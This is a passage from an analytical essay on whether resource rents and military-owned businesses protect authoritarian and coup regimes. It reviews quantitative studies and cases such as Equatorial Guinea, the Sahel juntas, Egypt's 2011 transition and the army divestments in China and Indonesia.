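| Algeria, 2019: the army pushes out President Bouteflika after mass protests | No | Yes | No |
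| Equatorial Guinea, 1996–2025: President Obiang receives large oil revenues | No | Yes | Yes |

A study that counts only transitions to democracy records the same result for four of these five cases, even though the shah was overthrown and Obiang has stayed in power.

### Comparing countries with each other

Ross studied the first outcome, the level of democracy, with data for 1971–1997. He scored each political system from 0 to 10 and controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. A one-standard-deviation increase in dependence on oil exports lowered the score by 0.49 points after five years. A country as dependent on oil as Angola or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points.

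The predicted loss was larger in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the score would fall by 0.16 points.

A few countries may have strongly influenced the result. When Ross treated the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula as a special group, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant.

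Ross found an effect of similar size for other minerals, but this result has held up less well. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, note that later studies linked oil, but not other minerals, to fewer transitions to democracy. Botswana, which tops Ross's list of countries dependent on non-fuel minerals, has held regular elections since independence. Evidence about oil therefore may not apply to Sudan's gold or Niger's uranium.

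Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, studied regime change in 104 countries between 1973 and 2001. He measured non-tax revenue as government spending minus taxes, so it also included borrowing. This revenue paid for 27 percent of government spending on average, 38 percent in Pakistan and 44 percent in Egypt.

Morrison generally counted a regime change when a country moved at least three points on a scale from −10 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic). This happened in about 5 percent of his yearly observations. When a dictatorship that scored −7 fell from the 90th percentile of non-tax revenue to the 10th, its risk of regime change rose by 132 percent, which would turn a yearly risk of 5 percent into almost 12 percent. A fall from the 75th percentile to the 50th raised the risk by 30 percent, which would turn 5 percent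 into 6.5 percent.

The effect was even stronger in democracies. Morrison therefore argues that non-tax revenue protects whatever kind of regime receives it, instead of favouring dictatorship.

His measure of regime change may miss some coups. If one group of officers overthrows another and governs just as harshly, the country's score may not change. His revenue figures also leave out much of what armies earn. He calculated non-tax revenue from government spending and taxes, and the profits of off-budget military companies appear in neither, so his results are weak evidence about military businesses.

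### Why fixed effects change the answer

It is hard to isolate the effect of oil by comparing different countries, because Kuwait and Portugal, for example, differ in many other ways. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline so that the estimate uses only changes within each country over time.

Suppose, with invented scores, that an oil country rises from 2 to 3 out of 10 for democracy while a country without oil rises from 3 to 7. There are three ways to estimate the effect of oil:

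- Comparing the two countries at the end suggests that oil costs 4 points.
- Comparing the oil country only with its own past suggests that oil does no harm, because its score rose by 1.
- Comparing the two changes suggests that oil costs 3 points, because the other country's score rose by 4.

The last estimate allows for permanent differences between the countries and for worldwide trends, but it still assumes that the first country would have followed the same path as the second without oil.

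Fixed effects can also remove useful cases, because some models drop any country whose regime never changes, even if oil is the reason it lasted. Morrison lost 53 percent of his observations when he added fixed effects for countries and years. Non-tax revenue still appeared to stabilise regimes, but the result, like Ross's oil effect, was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

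### Two centuries or thirty years?

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid misleading comparisons by following countries over much longer periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found that increased reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarianism, and some results suggested a "resource blessing".

Haber and Menaldo graphed democracy and resource income in 53 countries that relied on resources. In just eight of them, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose. In 19 it tended to rise, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also ran a regression on 163 countries, with fixed effects for countries and years, and found that more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

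Andersen and Ross used the same data to challenge both results. The 53 graphs compare resource-rich countries only with their own past, like the second calculation in the example. Many of these countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much faster.

The regression includes countries without oil, but Andersen and Ross object that it covers too long a period. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the rent until governments nationalised oil fields or renegotiated contracts in the 1960s and 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. The regression assumes the same effect from 1800 to 2006, but governments usually got most of the money only in about the last 30 years of that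 period.

Between 1940 and 1980, transitions to democracy were about equally common in countries with and without oil, at roughly 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70 percent in countries without much oil and 1.56 percent in those producing more than $100 worth per person. If those rates held for 20 years, the chance of a transition would be 53 percent in the first group and 27 percent in the second. Among countries producing more than $500 worth per person, the yearly rate was 0.74 percent.

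When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change around 1980, the effect also turned negative in the regressions with fixed effects. But its size depends heavily on the year they chose for the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They argue that no single year is exactly right because governments gained control of their oil at different times.

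They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change. Still, their explanation fits the idea of independent income better than a constant effect since 1800 does, because rent that goes to a foreign company cannot free a ruler from depending on taxpayers. For the period since 1980, they have the stronger case. The effect is modest, though. Even with the break in the best-fitting year, adding oil to their model raises the share of variation in democracy scores it explains from 46 to only 46.34 percent.

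### Protection against other officers

Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015), in *Oil and autocratic regime survival*, separated dictatorships that end in democracy from those that give way to another dictatorship. After accounting for lasting differences between cases, they found that oil income lowered the chance that a rival group would overthrow the regime and set up a new dictatorship, but did not lower the chance of democratization.

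This study and Andersen and Ross's measure different things, so their findings can differ without contradicting each other. Andersen and Ross compared transition rates without fixed effects, and their main regressions use democracy scores as the outcome, which can change without a transition. Oil could therefore keep a dictatorship from loosening its rule without changing its chance of becoming a democracy.

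The finding about rival groups is more relevant to coup regimes. Wright and colleagues also found that oil income raises military spending, which they think may deter coups. In *How oil helps dictatorships survive*, they add that the resulting stability may spare citizens the violence and economic destruction that often come when one dictatorship replaces another.

Nordvik (2019), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, found that military spending can have the opposite effect. Oil price shocks promoted coups in countries that produce oil mainly on land and prevented them in countries that produce it mainly at sea. Nordvik's 2014 working paper found a similar difference in data on 172 countries from 1900 to 2012.

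He thinks the likely reason is that governments expand their armies when they have oil on land but not when it is offshore. A larger army may protect the oil, but it can also turn against the ruler. Price shocks are useful for testing this because most rulers cannot influence the world price of oil, though those of large exporters can. But the shocks cannot prove that army size explains the difference, because countries with onshore and offshore oil may differ in other ways.

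The location of oil also seems to affect rebellion. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei 2021), which used data on 132 countries from 1962 to 2009, found that oil windfalls escalated conflict where most oil was onshore and reduced it where most was offshore. Rebels can attack pipelines on land or tax people who live near wells, but few can reach offshore platforms.

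Wright and colleagues expect military spending to deter coups, while Nordvik expects a large army to make them more likely. Both could be right, depending on how a ruler spends the money. Higher pay gives officers more to lose if a coup fails, but extra battalions give more officers the means to attempt one. Figures for total military spending do not separate pay from extra battalions.

Oil also seems to help rulers against unarmed opponents. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) cites Kirisci and Demirhan's finding that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to fail as a state's oil revenue rose.

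Lee (2021), in *Petro-friends*, found that foreign ownership of the oil sector improves a leader's chances of staying in office. Nationalisation may bring a government more money, but a leader who expels foreign companies may lose their skilled workers and the support of their home governments.

### Equatorial Guinea

Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle, Francisco Macías Nguema, in August 1979. Equatorial Guinea earned little from oil until the large offshore Zafiro field began production in 1996. Obiang was still president at the end of 2025, more than 46 years after the coup.

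He had already governed for about 17 years before the country became a major oil producer, relying on relatives in senior posts, Moroccan bodyguards and foreign aid. The same methods probably explain some of his later success. A ruler who has survived that long may also be better than most at defeating rivals, with or without oil.

Oil gave Obiang far more money, and he controlled it personally. In 2004, a US Senate investigation examined accounts that Equatorial Guinea's government and ruling family held at Riggs Bank in Washington, with balances of up to $700 million. Withdrawals from the main oil account required two signatures, one from Obiang and one from either his son or his nephew. Obiang didn't have to go through a board of officers like the one at MEHL in Myanmar to get the money.

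The oil fields also suited him politically. They lie offshore, so he did not need a large army to guard them, and foreign companies provided most of the expertise. This fits what Nordvik and Lee found, though one country's experience is not enough to confirm their explanations.

The population benefited much less. The World Bank classed Equatorial Guinea as a high-income country for some years, but the government spent little of its budget on health and education. This does not fit Morrison's explanation that non-tax revenue keeps dictators in power by letting them spend more on poorer citizens. Obiang relied more on his family, patronage and repression.

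Oil also made the presidency more attractive to others. In March 2004, police in Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann, a former British officer, and dozens of other mercenaries on their way to overthrow Obiang. They planned to install an exiled politician, and their backers expected to profit from the country's oil.

Equatorial Guinea's oil production peaked in the mid-2000s and had fallen by well over half by the early 2020s. World oil prices also collapsed in 2014, and the economy shrank in most of the following years. The government sought a loan from the IMF in 2019, and ExxonMobil, which had operated the Zafiro field, left in 2024. Obiang stayed in power throughout. Either savings and loans replaced enough of the lost income, or his rule had never depended on oil as much as its overlap with the oil boom suggests.

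### Gold and uranium in the Sahel

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger exported minerals before their recent coups, so mineral income had not protected the governments that soldiers overthrew. In Burkina Faso, it did not protect the first junta either. Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba took power in January 2022, and Captain Ibrahim Traoré removed him eight months later. The new rulers of all three countries then demanded a larger share of mining income.

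| Country | Recent coups | Main changes in mining |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020 and May 2021 | A 2023 code lets the state and local investors own up to 35 percent of new mines, up from 20 percent |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | A 2024 code raises the state's free share of mines from 10 to 15 percent; in 2025 the government transfers five gold-mining assets to a state company |
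| Niger | July 2023 | In 2024 the government withdraws the French company Orano's licence for the Imouraren uranium deposit; in 2025 it nationalises Orano's Somaïr mine |

A junta can quickly collect money from mines that foreigners have already built, as Mali's has done. It detained employees of the Canadian company Barrick, seized about three tonnes of its gold and, in June 2025, had a court put the Loulo-Gounkoto mines under a temporary administrator. Barrick settled that November, reportedly for about $430 million. In December, Mali's finance minister said that an audit of mining companies had brought in more than $1 billion in arrears.

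Such sums can make a large difference to a military government. Russia's Wagner group, which sent fighters to Mali in late 2021, reportedly cost about $10 million a month. At that price, the Barrick settlement would have paid for more than three and a half years of Wagner's services.

But companies pay arrears only once, and the government must then rely on royalties, taxes and dividends from current production. Mali's industrial gold output fell from about 66 tonnes in 2023 to 51 in 2024, before the temporary administrator took over Barrick's mines. The average gold price rose by about 23 percent over the same period, so the value of the output fell only slightly. High prices can hide the damage from a dispute for several years. They also make it hard to tell how much extra income the new mining code has brought.

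Barrick got its mines back under the settlement with Mali's junta. The junta could take gold and detain employees, but it still preferred to have an experienced foreign company run the country's largest gold complex. In Burkina Faso, the state now has to pay for fuel, machinery and security at the mines it has taken over. It also keeps more of any profit and bears more of any loss.

Niger has had more trouble making money from the asset it seized. Orano still claims rights to the uranium mined at Somaïr, and in September 2025 an international arbitration tribunal ordered Niger not to sell the disputed stock. Two months later, Niger's government said it would sell uranium on the open market, and a convoy left the mine. A buyer would risk a lawsuit, and only a few companies and governments can legally handle large amounts of uranium. Gold is much easier to sell, as the trade from Sudan shows.

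Niger also depends on oil buyers and on its neighbour Benin. In 2024, the Chinese state oil company CNPC agreed to advance the government $400 million, which it would repay with interest in crude. Niger exports its crude through a pipeline to Benin's coast, and in May 2024 Benin temporarily blocked shipments because Niger refused to reopen their land border. The government had already lost much of its foreign aid because of the coup, and in October 2023 it cut that year's budget by about 40 percent.

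By the end of 2025, the new mining income had not brought security to any of the three countries. Fighters linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State operated across large parts of them. In Burkina Faso, an al-Qaeda affiliate killed hundreds of people at Barsalogho in August 2024. From September 2025, the same group attacked fuel convoys bound for Mali's capital, Bamako. Fuel became so scarce that the government closed schools nationwide for two weeks.

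The juntas inherited these insurgencies, and security might have been even worse without the mining money. The money has also not stopped officers from plotting, according to the juntas. Burkina Faso's government said in April 2025 that it had foiled a coup attempt. That August, Mali arrested dozens of soldiers, including two generals, over an alleged plot to destabilise the government.

All three juntas were nonetheless still in power at the end of 2025. Their mining policies may have helped by winning public support, which revenue figures do not measure. Many citizens welcomed the demands on foreign companies, especially French ones, and a ruler can gain support by seizing a mine even if the mine later loses money. But independent income was supposed to help rulers stay in power by making them less reliant on public support.

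### When prices fall or buyers leave

A fall in rents does not immediately leave a government short of money. Andersen and Ross point out that most oil-rich countries have savings funds to smooth out changes in revenue and tend to borrow heavily when prices fall. This is one reason studies that look for political change within a single year may find little.

Morrison argues that large debts endanger a government when lenders refuse to provide more money. If lenders lose confidence just as oil income falls, the government has to cut spending, raise taxes or create money. A junta under sanctions can reach that point sooner because fewer lenders will deal with it.

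Losing foreign aid can have a similar effect. Morrison cites Nicolas van de Walle's argument that a fiscal crisis encouraged democratization in Africa, partly because donors became less willing to help governments that violated human rights. Leaders then had less money for patronage, and their elites were more likely to split.

Algeria shows how a fall in rents can open up a political system without ending military control. Oil prices roughly halved in 1986, and the government cut imports and spending. Riots followed in October 1988, and a new constitution allowed opposition parties the next year. In December 1991, an Islamist party won the first round of parliamentary elections. The army forced the president to resign in January 1992 and cancelled the second round.

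## Do businesses make officers loyal to the ruler?

Rulers let officers run companies partly to keep them content, but this also gives the army money and interests of its own. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, describe the general dilemma that strengthening an army makes it more satisfied and better able to fight the ruler's enemies, but may also make it able to overthrow him.

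If business profits make officers loyal, armies that run businesses should attempt fewer coups, because officers who fail would lose their benefits and any hope of a job in those businesses after retirement. Profits could instead make an army independent of the ruler, making it easier for officers to abandon one who threatens their businesses or can no longer protect them.

Companies make officers loyal to the ruler only if the officers would lose the income when he falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers could expect 25 a year from ruling the country themselves, after allowing for the risk that their coup fails. The ruler pays them 20 and lets them run companies that earn another 8. If the profits depend on contracts that would end with his rule, the officers compare 28 with 25 and leave him in place. If they would keep the profits after a coup, they compare 28 with 33, and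 a coup still offers them 5 more, just as it would if they had no companies.

### Which armies get companies?

Izadi (2022), in *State Security or Exploitation*, uses original cross-country data on when armies went into business. She finds that armies are more likely to do so when their institutional interests are at risk and when the government relies on them to stay in power. For example, Sri Lanka's army had a weaker claim to its budget after it defeated the Tamil Tiger rebels in May 2009. President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government then encouraged it to sell food and run hotels, restaurants and travel agencies.

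Izadi's study explains why armies get companies, but not whether the companies keep them loyal. She suggests that an army might stay loyal only to leaders who protect its business. Her example is Venezuela, where President Nicolás Maduro gave military leaders control over industries and, by 2022, had survived a long political crisis. This one case cannot show that he survived because of the companies.

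In December 2025, Izadi presented data on 151 countries from 1960 to 2020, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *University of Rhode Island Professor Examines Suspicious Military Economic Overlap*. Large, sudden losses of foreign aid were associated with new military-run firms. Liberia's armed forces announced a farming company shortly after the United States froze aid in early 2025. Army leaders told Izadi that the government had chosen the army for its organisation, low costs and public trust.

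### Coups in autocracies with army companies

The most direct test of whether military businesses prevent coups is Prina's doctoral dissertation, *Taking Care of Their Own* (2017), which analysed coup attempts in about 150 countries between 1960 and 2010. Prina counted an army as having businesses only if it controlled both commercial firms and arms production through its own established organisations. Ecuador's army does not count because, in his data, it has commercial companies but no arms industry.

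In autocracies, the estimated chance of a coup attempt was 5.8 percent a year where the army had no businesses and 1.4 percent where it did. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt would be 45 percent without businesses and 13 percent with them. The lower rate rests on very few events, since only five of the 106 coup attempts in autocracies happened where the army had businesses. Prina found no effect in democracies in the main model.

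The effect weakened above an average income of about $7,000 per person, though Prina had only 18 yearly observations of autocracies with army businesses above that level. He also argues that the longer army businesses exist, the better they protect rulers. His results for autocracies support this. The trend in the full sample is not statistically significant, though he says it is.

### Did the companies prevent the coups?

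Rulers choose which armies get companies, so comparing coups in armies with and without them can mislead. If rulers give companies to the armies most likely to revolt, the comparison understates how much the companies help prevent coups. If secure rulers are more willing to let officers trade, it overstates the benefit. One solution would be to find an outside event that gives armies companies and is otherwise unconnected with coups, but Prina knew of none.

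He argues that his results understate the benefit, but his figures suggest that they overstate it. The table groups his yearly observations, for all types of regime, by the estimated risk of a coup attempt in the previous year.

| Earlier coup risk | Years with army businesses | Share with a coup attempt | Years without army businesses | Share with a coup attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 569 | 2.1% | 1,955 | 3.0% |
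| High | 224 | 5.4% | 2,769 | 6.0% |

Armies had businesses in about 23 percent of the low-risk years but only 7 percent of the high-risk years. Part of the apparent benefit of military businesses may therefore come from coup risk that was low for other reasons. Within both the low-risk and high-risk groups, coup attempts were only slightly rarer where the army had businesses.

The table doesn't prove that companies fail to prevent coups. It includes democracies, which may hide a larger effect in autocracies. It also counts every year in which businesses existed, not just the first, so some of the low risk may result from companies that rulers granted long before.

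Prina's estimate for autocracies became larger when he used country fixed effects, but this left only 914 of his 2,125 observations. His printed results are also identical with and without an adjustment for worldwide changes over time, which suggests a mistake. That adjustment matters because coups became rarer around the world as army businesses spread.

Rulers who give the army companies may also favour it in other ways. Among autocracies with average incomes below $7,000, those with army businesses spent $7,948 per soldier and the others spent $4,347. Prina controls for this spending, but not for every other favour, such as promotions or protection from prosecution. His evidence that coups are rarer in autocracies with army businesses is therefore stronger than his evidence that the businesses prevent them.

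### How civilian rulers can outbid a coup

Diwan (2020), in *Armed Forces in Power and in Business*, argues that civilian rulers can afford to pay officers more than officers could earn by ruling, because civilians can enlarge the economy by cooperating with private business, while armies, in what he admits is a caricature, can only coerce. In the example above, a civilian ruler who draws 60 a year from the economy can pay officers 28 and keep 32, while the officers would get only 25 if they ruled.

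A civilian ruler can also keep the army too small to threaten him, as Morocco's kings and Tunisia's President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali did. Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Sudan and Syria instead used money from abroad to maintain large armies and treat them well.

Diwan thinks rulers turn to military businesses when public money runs short. Egypt's government spending fell from 62 percent of GDP in 1981 to 33 percent by the end of Mubarak's rule, and its military spending fell from 8 percent of GDP in 1984 to about 2 percent in 2015. Mubarak therefore encouraged the army to earn money in markets where it had political advantages. Sudan's army, by contrast, kept its budget when oil revenue collapsed, and its share of government spending rose from 21 percent in 2007 to 31 percent in 2017. Bashir pushed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) to finance itself.

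In Algeria, the army stayed largely out of business, but its share of government spending rose from 8 percent in 2008 to over 15 percent in 2017. The army still forced out President Bouteflika in 2019. Diwan argues that generous pay no longer keeps officers loyal when a democratic movement threatens to replace the ruler. An elected government cannot credibly promise to keep overpaying officers, so they have a reason to take control themselves.

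His claim about economic management is too strong as a general rule. South Korea's economy grew very fast under General Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup and worked closely with private conglomerates. Paying officers from the budget also has a weakness, because a ruler can later cut the pay he promised. Prina thinks companies can offer officers more lasting benefits than a pay rise. But the harder the companies are to take away, the less the officers need the ruler who granted them.

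### Egypt's army and Mubarak in 2011

Mubarak let the army's businesses grow for most of his thirty years in power. In 1986, conscripts in the Central Security Forces, a police force of about 300,000, rebelled over poor conditions and a rumour that the government would extend their service. The army put down the revolt within days and left Mubarak in office.

Mass protests against Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. When the police lost control of the streets three days later, he sent in the army. On 31 January, the army called the protesters' demands legitimate and promised not to use force against them. Soldiers mostly stood by on 2 February when Mubarak's supporters attacked the crowd in Cairo's Tahrir Square. On 10 February, the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces met without Mubarak, and that evening he refused to resign. The next day, his vice president, Omar Suleiman, announced that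 Mubarak had stepped down and handed power to the council.

Prina argues that this was formally a resignation, not a coup attempt. Under the constitution, however, the speaker of parliament should have taken over, not a council of generals. His data end in 2010, so the case does not affect his statistics either way.

One explanation is that officers feared Mubarak's son Gamal and the businessmen around him. Gamal had never completed his military service, yet his father seemed to be preparing him for the presidency. Officers told US diplomats that they had serious reservations about privatisation, according to a cable that WikiLeaks later published. After Mubarak fell, the authorities imprisoned Gamal and his brother, and the new rulers quietly ended the sales of state companies.

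However, the army had done fairly well out of privatisation. The government did not privatise the army's companies, and the army acquired others at what some experts considered well below their market value. The later arrests are also weak evidence of the army's motives in February. Diwan observes that new military rulers in Algeria, Sudan and Egypt attacked their predecessors' business partners to keep money from potential opponents. Egypt's generals would have had that reason whether or not they had feared Gamal.

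The timing also does not fit well with the idea that officers removed Mubarak only to stop Gamal from succeeding him. Mubarak appointed Suleiman, the intelligence chief, as vice president on 29 January, and on 1 February he promised not to run again. Gamal lost his post in the ruling party on 5 February. Officers who only wanted to stop Gamal could have kept Mubarak until the election that September, unless they thought Mubarak would break his promise once the protests ended.

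The risks of defending Mubarak explain the timing better. The protesters came from all parts of Egyptian society, and their target was Mubarak rather than the army. Soldiers would have had to shoot many of them, and conscripts might have refused. A massacre could also have endangered the $1.3 billion in annual military aid from the United States, which was publicly urging restraint.

The generals did not oppose mass violence in principle. In August 2013, after they had overthrown Morsi, security forces killed hundreds of his supporters in a single day. By then the army was defending a government it had installed, and its opponents came mainly from one political camp.

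The army's companies gave the generals no reason to save Mubarak in 2011, because officers by then received the benefits from their own commanders and did not expect to lose them when he left. Prina suggests that Mubarak might have saved himself by handing over more companies in his last weeks, but this seems unlikely because a ruler who is about to fall cannot guarantee such a gift. The companies may have helped to keep officers content in quieter years.

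### Can the ruler take the money back?

In Egypt, Sisi has some leverage over his officers because he controls Mustaqbal Misr, a development agency tied to the air force. In Sudan, Bashir's successors had little control over Hemedti's gold business, and the army went to war with Hemedti's Rapid Support Forces, which had their own funding.

Trying to withdraw the money can also provoke the coup that a ruler fears. Under Morsi, the military's share of public spending fell from 6 to 4.3 percent, which Diwan interprets as an attempt to weaken it. According to Prina, Morsi's Muslim Brotherhood built business networks that excluded the army's main companies and tried to steer investment away from areas where those companies were concentrated. The army removed him after a year. These threats may not have been decisive, because Morsi also faced huge protests, and the constitution adopted under him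 left the military budget to a council on which officers had a strong position.

Civilian control and military business can coexist. Turkey's army has kept large companies but become politically marginal, while Egypt's army controls the state (Carnegie Endowment 2020).

### Generals, junior officers and conscripts

Companies may make generals loyal without affecting the officers below them. Prina expects senior officers to value the prospect of company jobs after they retire, and junior officers to value housing, scholarships and pensions. A ruler cannot ignore the junior officers, because they also lead coups, as the Free Officers did in Egypt in 1952. If only generals profit, everyone below them may resent both the generals and the ruler.

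Sharing the money more widely means less for each person. Suppose an army's companies earn $100 million a year. That would give 500 generals $200,000 each, 20,000 officers $5,000 each, or an entire army of 400,000 people $250 each. In practice, as Izadi notes, senior officers decide how to spend the profits.

Even a broad scheme may not keep an army out of politics. Turkey's armed forces set up their compulsory pension fund in the 1960s but still intervened against civilian governments in 1971 and 1980. The high command led both interventions, so the fund's benefits were never at risk.

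Prina leaves ordinary soldiers out of his theory because they rarely seize power. But a ruler facing mass protests needs soldiers who will obey an order to shoot. Few studies have examined whether military businesses make soldiers more willing to obey. *Bread, butter, barricade* (2025), an article on military industry and mutinies, reports that no earlier study had tested how an army's businesses affect its rank and file.

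The effect on loyalty probably depends on whether soldiers share in the profits or only do the work. A conscript who has to work in an officer-run factory has one more reason to rebel. In Myanmar, soldiers who own MEHL shares can lose their dividends if they desert, but new conscripts without shares don't face that loss.

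## Can an army be made to give up its businesses?

China ordered its army to give up its businesses in 1998, and Indonesia did the same in 2004. China took away most of the large companies within about two years but let the army keep thousands of small ones. Indonesia missed its five-year deadline and then left the remaining companies with the army's foundations and cooperatives. Officers were not running the government in either country at the time, so these cases do not show that a coup regime would give up its income.

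### How China's army went into business

In 1985 China cut the budget of the People's Liberation Army and began to discharge a million soldiers, a quarter of the force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Military-Owned Businesses* (2001), this left the army with surplus people and less money. It first looked for profits in arms exports. Poly Technologies, an army company whose president was Deng Xiaoping's son-in-law, was probably behind a 1987 missile sale to Saudi Arabia that reportedly earned more than $3 billion. Poly later earned perhaps 80 percent of its profits from civilian trade.

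Chinese army units at every level started farms, factories, hotels and shops, and by 1993 the army owned an estimated 20,000 companies. Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on the Chinese military, estimated that its businesses earned $1 billion to $3 billion in 1997. About 90 percent of them were small, while some twenty conglomerates earned 80 percent of the profits. The government could take most of the profits by seizing these conglomerates, but to stop soldiers from trading it would have to reach thousands of local units.

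Military firms had large advantages over their competitors. They paid 9.9 percent income tax instead of the usual 33 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *Breaking ranks in PLA Inc*, and neither police nor customs officers could inspect the army's ships and planes.

### Smuggling and the order of July 1998

Freedom from inspection made smuggling easy. In mid-1998, oil cost 1,500 yuan a ton in China and 900 on the world market. *To Get Rich Is Unprofessional* (Mulvenon 2003) cites reports that smugglers brought in almost 42 million barrels a year, a third of the petroleum products on the retail market. At those prices, the difference was worth about 3.4 billion yuan ($410 million) a year, which smugglers shared with the officials and military units that helped them.

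Discipline suffered as well. In 1996, two officers of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, reportedly shot and wounded a policeman who was trying to intercept a tobacco smuggler's ship.

Accounts differ on what provoked the ban. In one, a report on corruption in six military and police companies angered Jiang Zemin, China's president and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. In the other, Premier Zhu Rongji accused a company under the army's political department of avoiding 50 million yuan in taxes, and Jiang then backed him. On 22 July 1998, Jiang ordered the army and armed police to stop all commercial activities. The leadership had decided on this a year earlier but had planned to wait until 2000, so the smuggling probably explains the timing of the order better than it explains the decision to ban military business.

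In *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations*, Mulvenon (2001) disagrees with the Hong Kong press's account of a struggle between the party and the army, because his interviews in Beijing suggested that most senior commanders were tired of corruption and wanted to concentrate on preparing for war. The resistance came from logistics officers, company managers and regional commands, who stood to lose their main source of income.

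### What China's army lost and kept

Hu Jintao, Jiang's chosen successor, led the group that supervised the divestment. In December 1998, less than five months after the order, the government announced that the army had given up its businesses. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Military Has Given Up Businesses, China Says* thought this was true mostly on paper. Officials followed the slogan "transfer first, solve the problems second", so the new owners inherited the firms' debts and surplus workers.

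According to Mulvenon, the army and armed police transferred 2,937 firms to local governments and closed 3,928, but kept another 8,000 to 10,000. They therefore gave up a little under half of their firms. They probably lost a much larger share of the profits, because the order targeted the conglomerates.

Even some large businesses were exempt. The air force kept its airline, the army kept telecommunications ventures, and Poly's arms trade moved to another military department. Officials also allowed "production", such as farms that fed soldiers, but banned "commerce", which meant dealing with customers.

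Some units hid firms inside institutions that inspectors were not checking. Others handed over bankrupt businesses but kept profitable ones or transferred them to officers' relatives. According to Mulvenon, an audit in early 1999 found that the army had withheld about 15 percent of its businesses. In 2001, the government began a second round of handovers, which was supposed to include more than 50 clothing and leather factories and 588 farms.

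Customs revenue later rose 41 percent to 224.2 billion yuan. Mulvenon dates the increase to 1999, but the South China Morning Post, writing soon after the customs department's announcement, dates it to 2000. China's imports also grew by more than a third in 2000, so reduced smuggling can account for only part of the extra revenue.

### The price of the army's consent

The army's leaders agreed to the order on the understanding that they would receive more budget money. Hong Kong newspapers reported figures of 15 to 50 billion yuan, but the 1999 budget reportedly included only 3 billion ($360 million) for lost business income. Mulvenon explains that the army had told Zhu its companies made 3.5 billion yuan in profit on 150 billion in revenue. It had understated its profits for years to save tax, and the government based the compensation on the declared figure. If Cheung's estimate of $1 billion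 to $3 billion in profits is right, the payment replaced between an eighth and just over a third of them.

The government also raised soldiers' pay, and the average soldier reportedly expected another 100 yuan a month. For an army of up to 3 million, that would cost as much as 3.6 billion yuan a year, more than the entire compensation. Local units had the most reason to worry, because they had controlled their firms' money directly and now had to trust headquarters to pass on their share of the budget.

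Many officers felt that the government had cheated them. Mulvenon's interviews suggest that a coincidence prevented an open split. In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade while officials were drawing up long-term budgets, and the army then got much larger increases than planned.

### The end of paid services

In November 2015, the party and the army announced that the military would give up its remaining "paid services" over three years. The services listed in *PLA Divestiture 2.0* include treating civilians in military hospitals, leasing warehouses and hiring out song and dance troupes. The army had therefore kept earning money from civilians for 17 years after Jiang's order.

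This time, the government cut off the income gradually. A Central Military Commission circular banned new contracts and extensions of old ones, according to Beijing Review's *China Terminates Paid Services in Military* (2016). The Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-Internal* cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that services in ten fields, such as nurseries and driving lessons, had to stop by the end of June 2017. Property rentals, medical care and three other fields had another year.

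Corruption has continued without these businesses. Xi Jinping has since removed many senior officers on corruption charges. Some of these officers worked in weapons purchasing, where an officer can take bribes without owning a company.

### Indonesia's foundations and cooperatives

Indonesia's army had to raise its own money during the war of independence against the Netherlands in 1945–1949, and some units turned to smuggling. The army took control of Dutch companies in the late 1950s. Human Rights Watch's *Military Finance in Indonesia* describes how the army's businesses then grew under General Suharto's military-dominated government, which ruled from 1967 to 1998. Private partners usually ran the firms, while the army supplied licences, timber concessions and state contracts. Army posts reached down to village level, so local commanders could also sell their influence.

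A 1974 regulation barred officers from private business but let them work for companies set up by non-profit bodies. The army's charitable foundations and soldiers' cooperatives therefore became its main business owners. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Anatomy of Military Economic Activity*, private investors often gave the military free shares without expecting it to help manage the firm. The dividends on those shares were mostly rent, because the investors were paying for the army's influence rather than its capital.

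The Asian financial crisis of 1997–1998 damaged this system more than any reform did. One researcher estimated that only a third of the army's companies survived. In 2000, the foundations contributed an amount equal to about 1 percent of the military budget.

### Law 34 and the missed deadline

In September 2004, parliament passed Law 34, which gave the government five years to take over all businesses that the armed forces owned "both directly and indirectly". It also banned soldiers from doing business, but did not define which activities counted and left the details to a presidential decree. President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, a retired general who took office that October, did not sign one until five days before the deadline in 2009.

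In the meantime, officials and the army made several counts of military businesses.

| Count | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Foundations, their companies and cooperative units in business | 25 foundations, 89 companies, 105 cooperative units |
| March 2006 | Individual business units | 1,520 |
| 2008 review, with data for the end of 2007 | Foundations, cooperatives and registered companies | 23 foundations, more than 1,000 cooperatives, 55 companies |
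| October 2009 announcement, based on an earlier review | Businesses under foundations | 109 |

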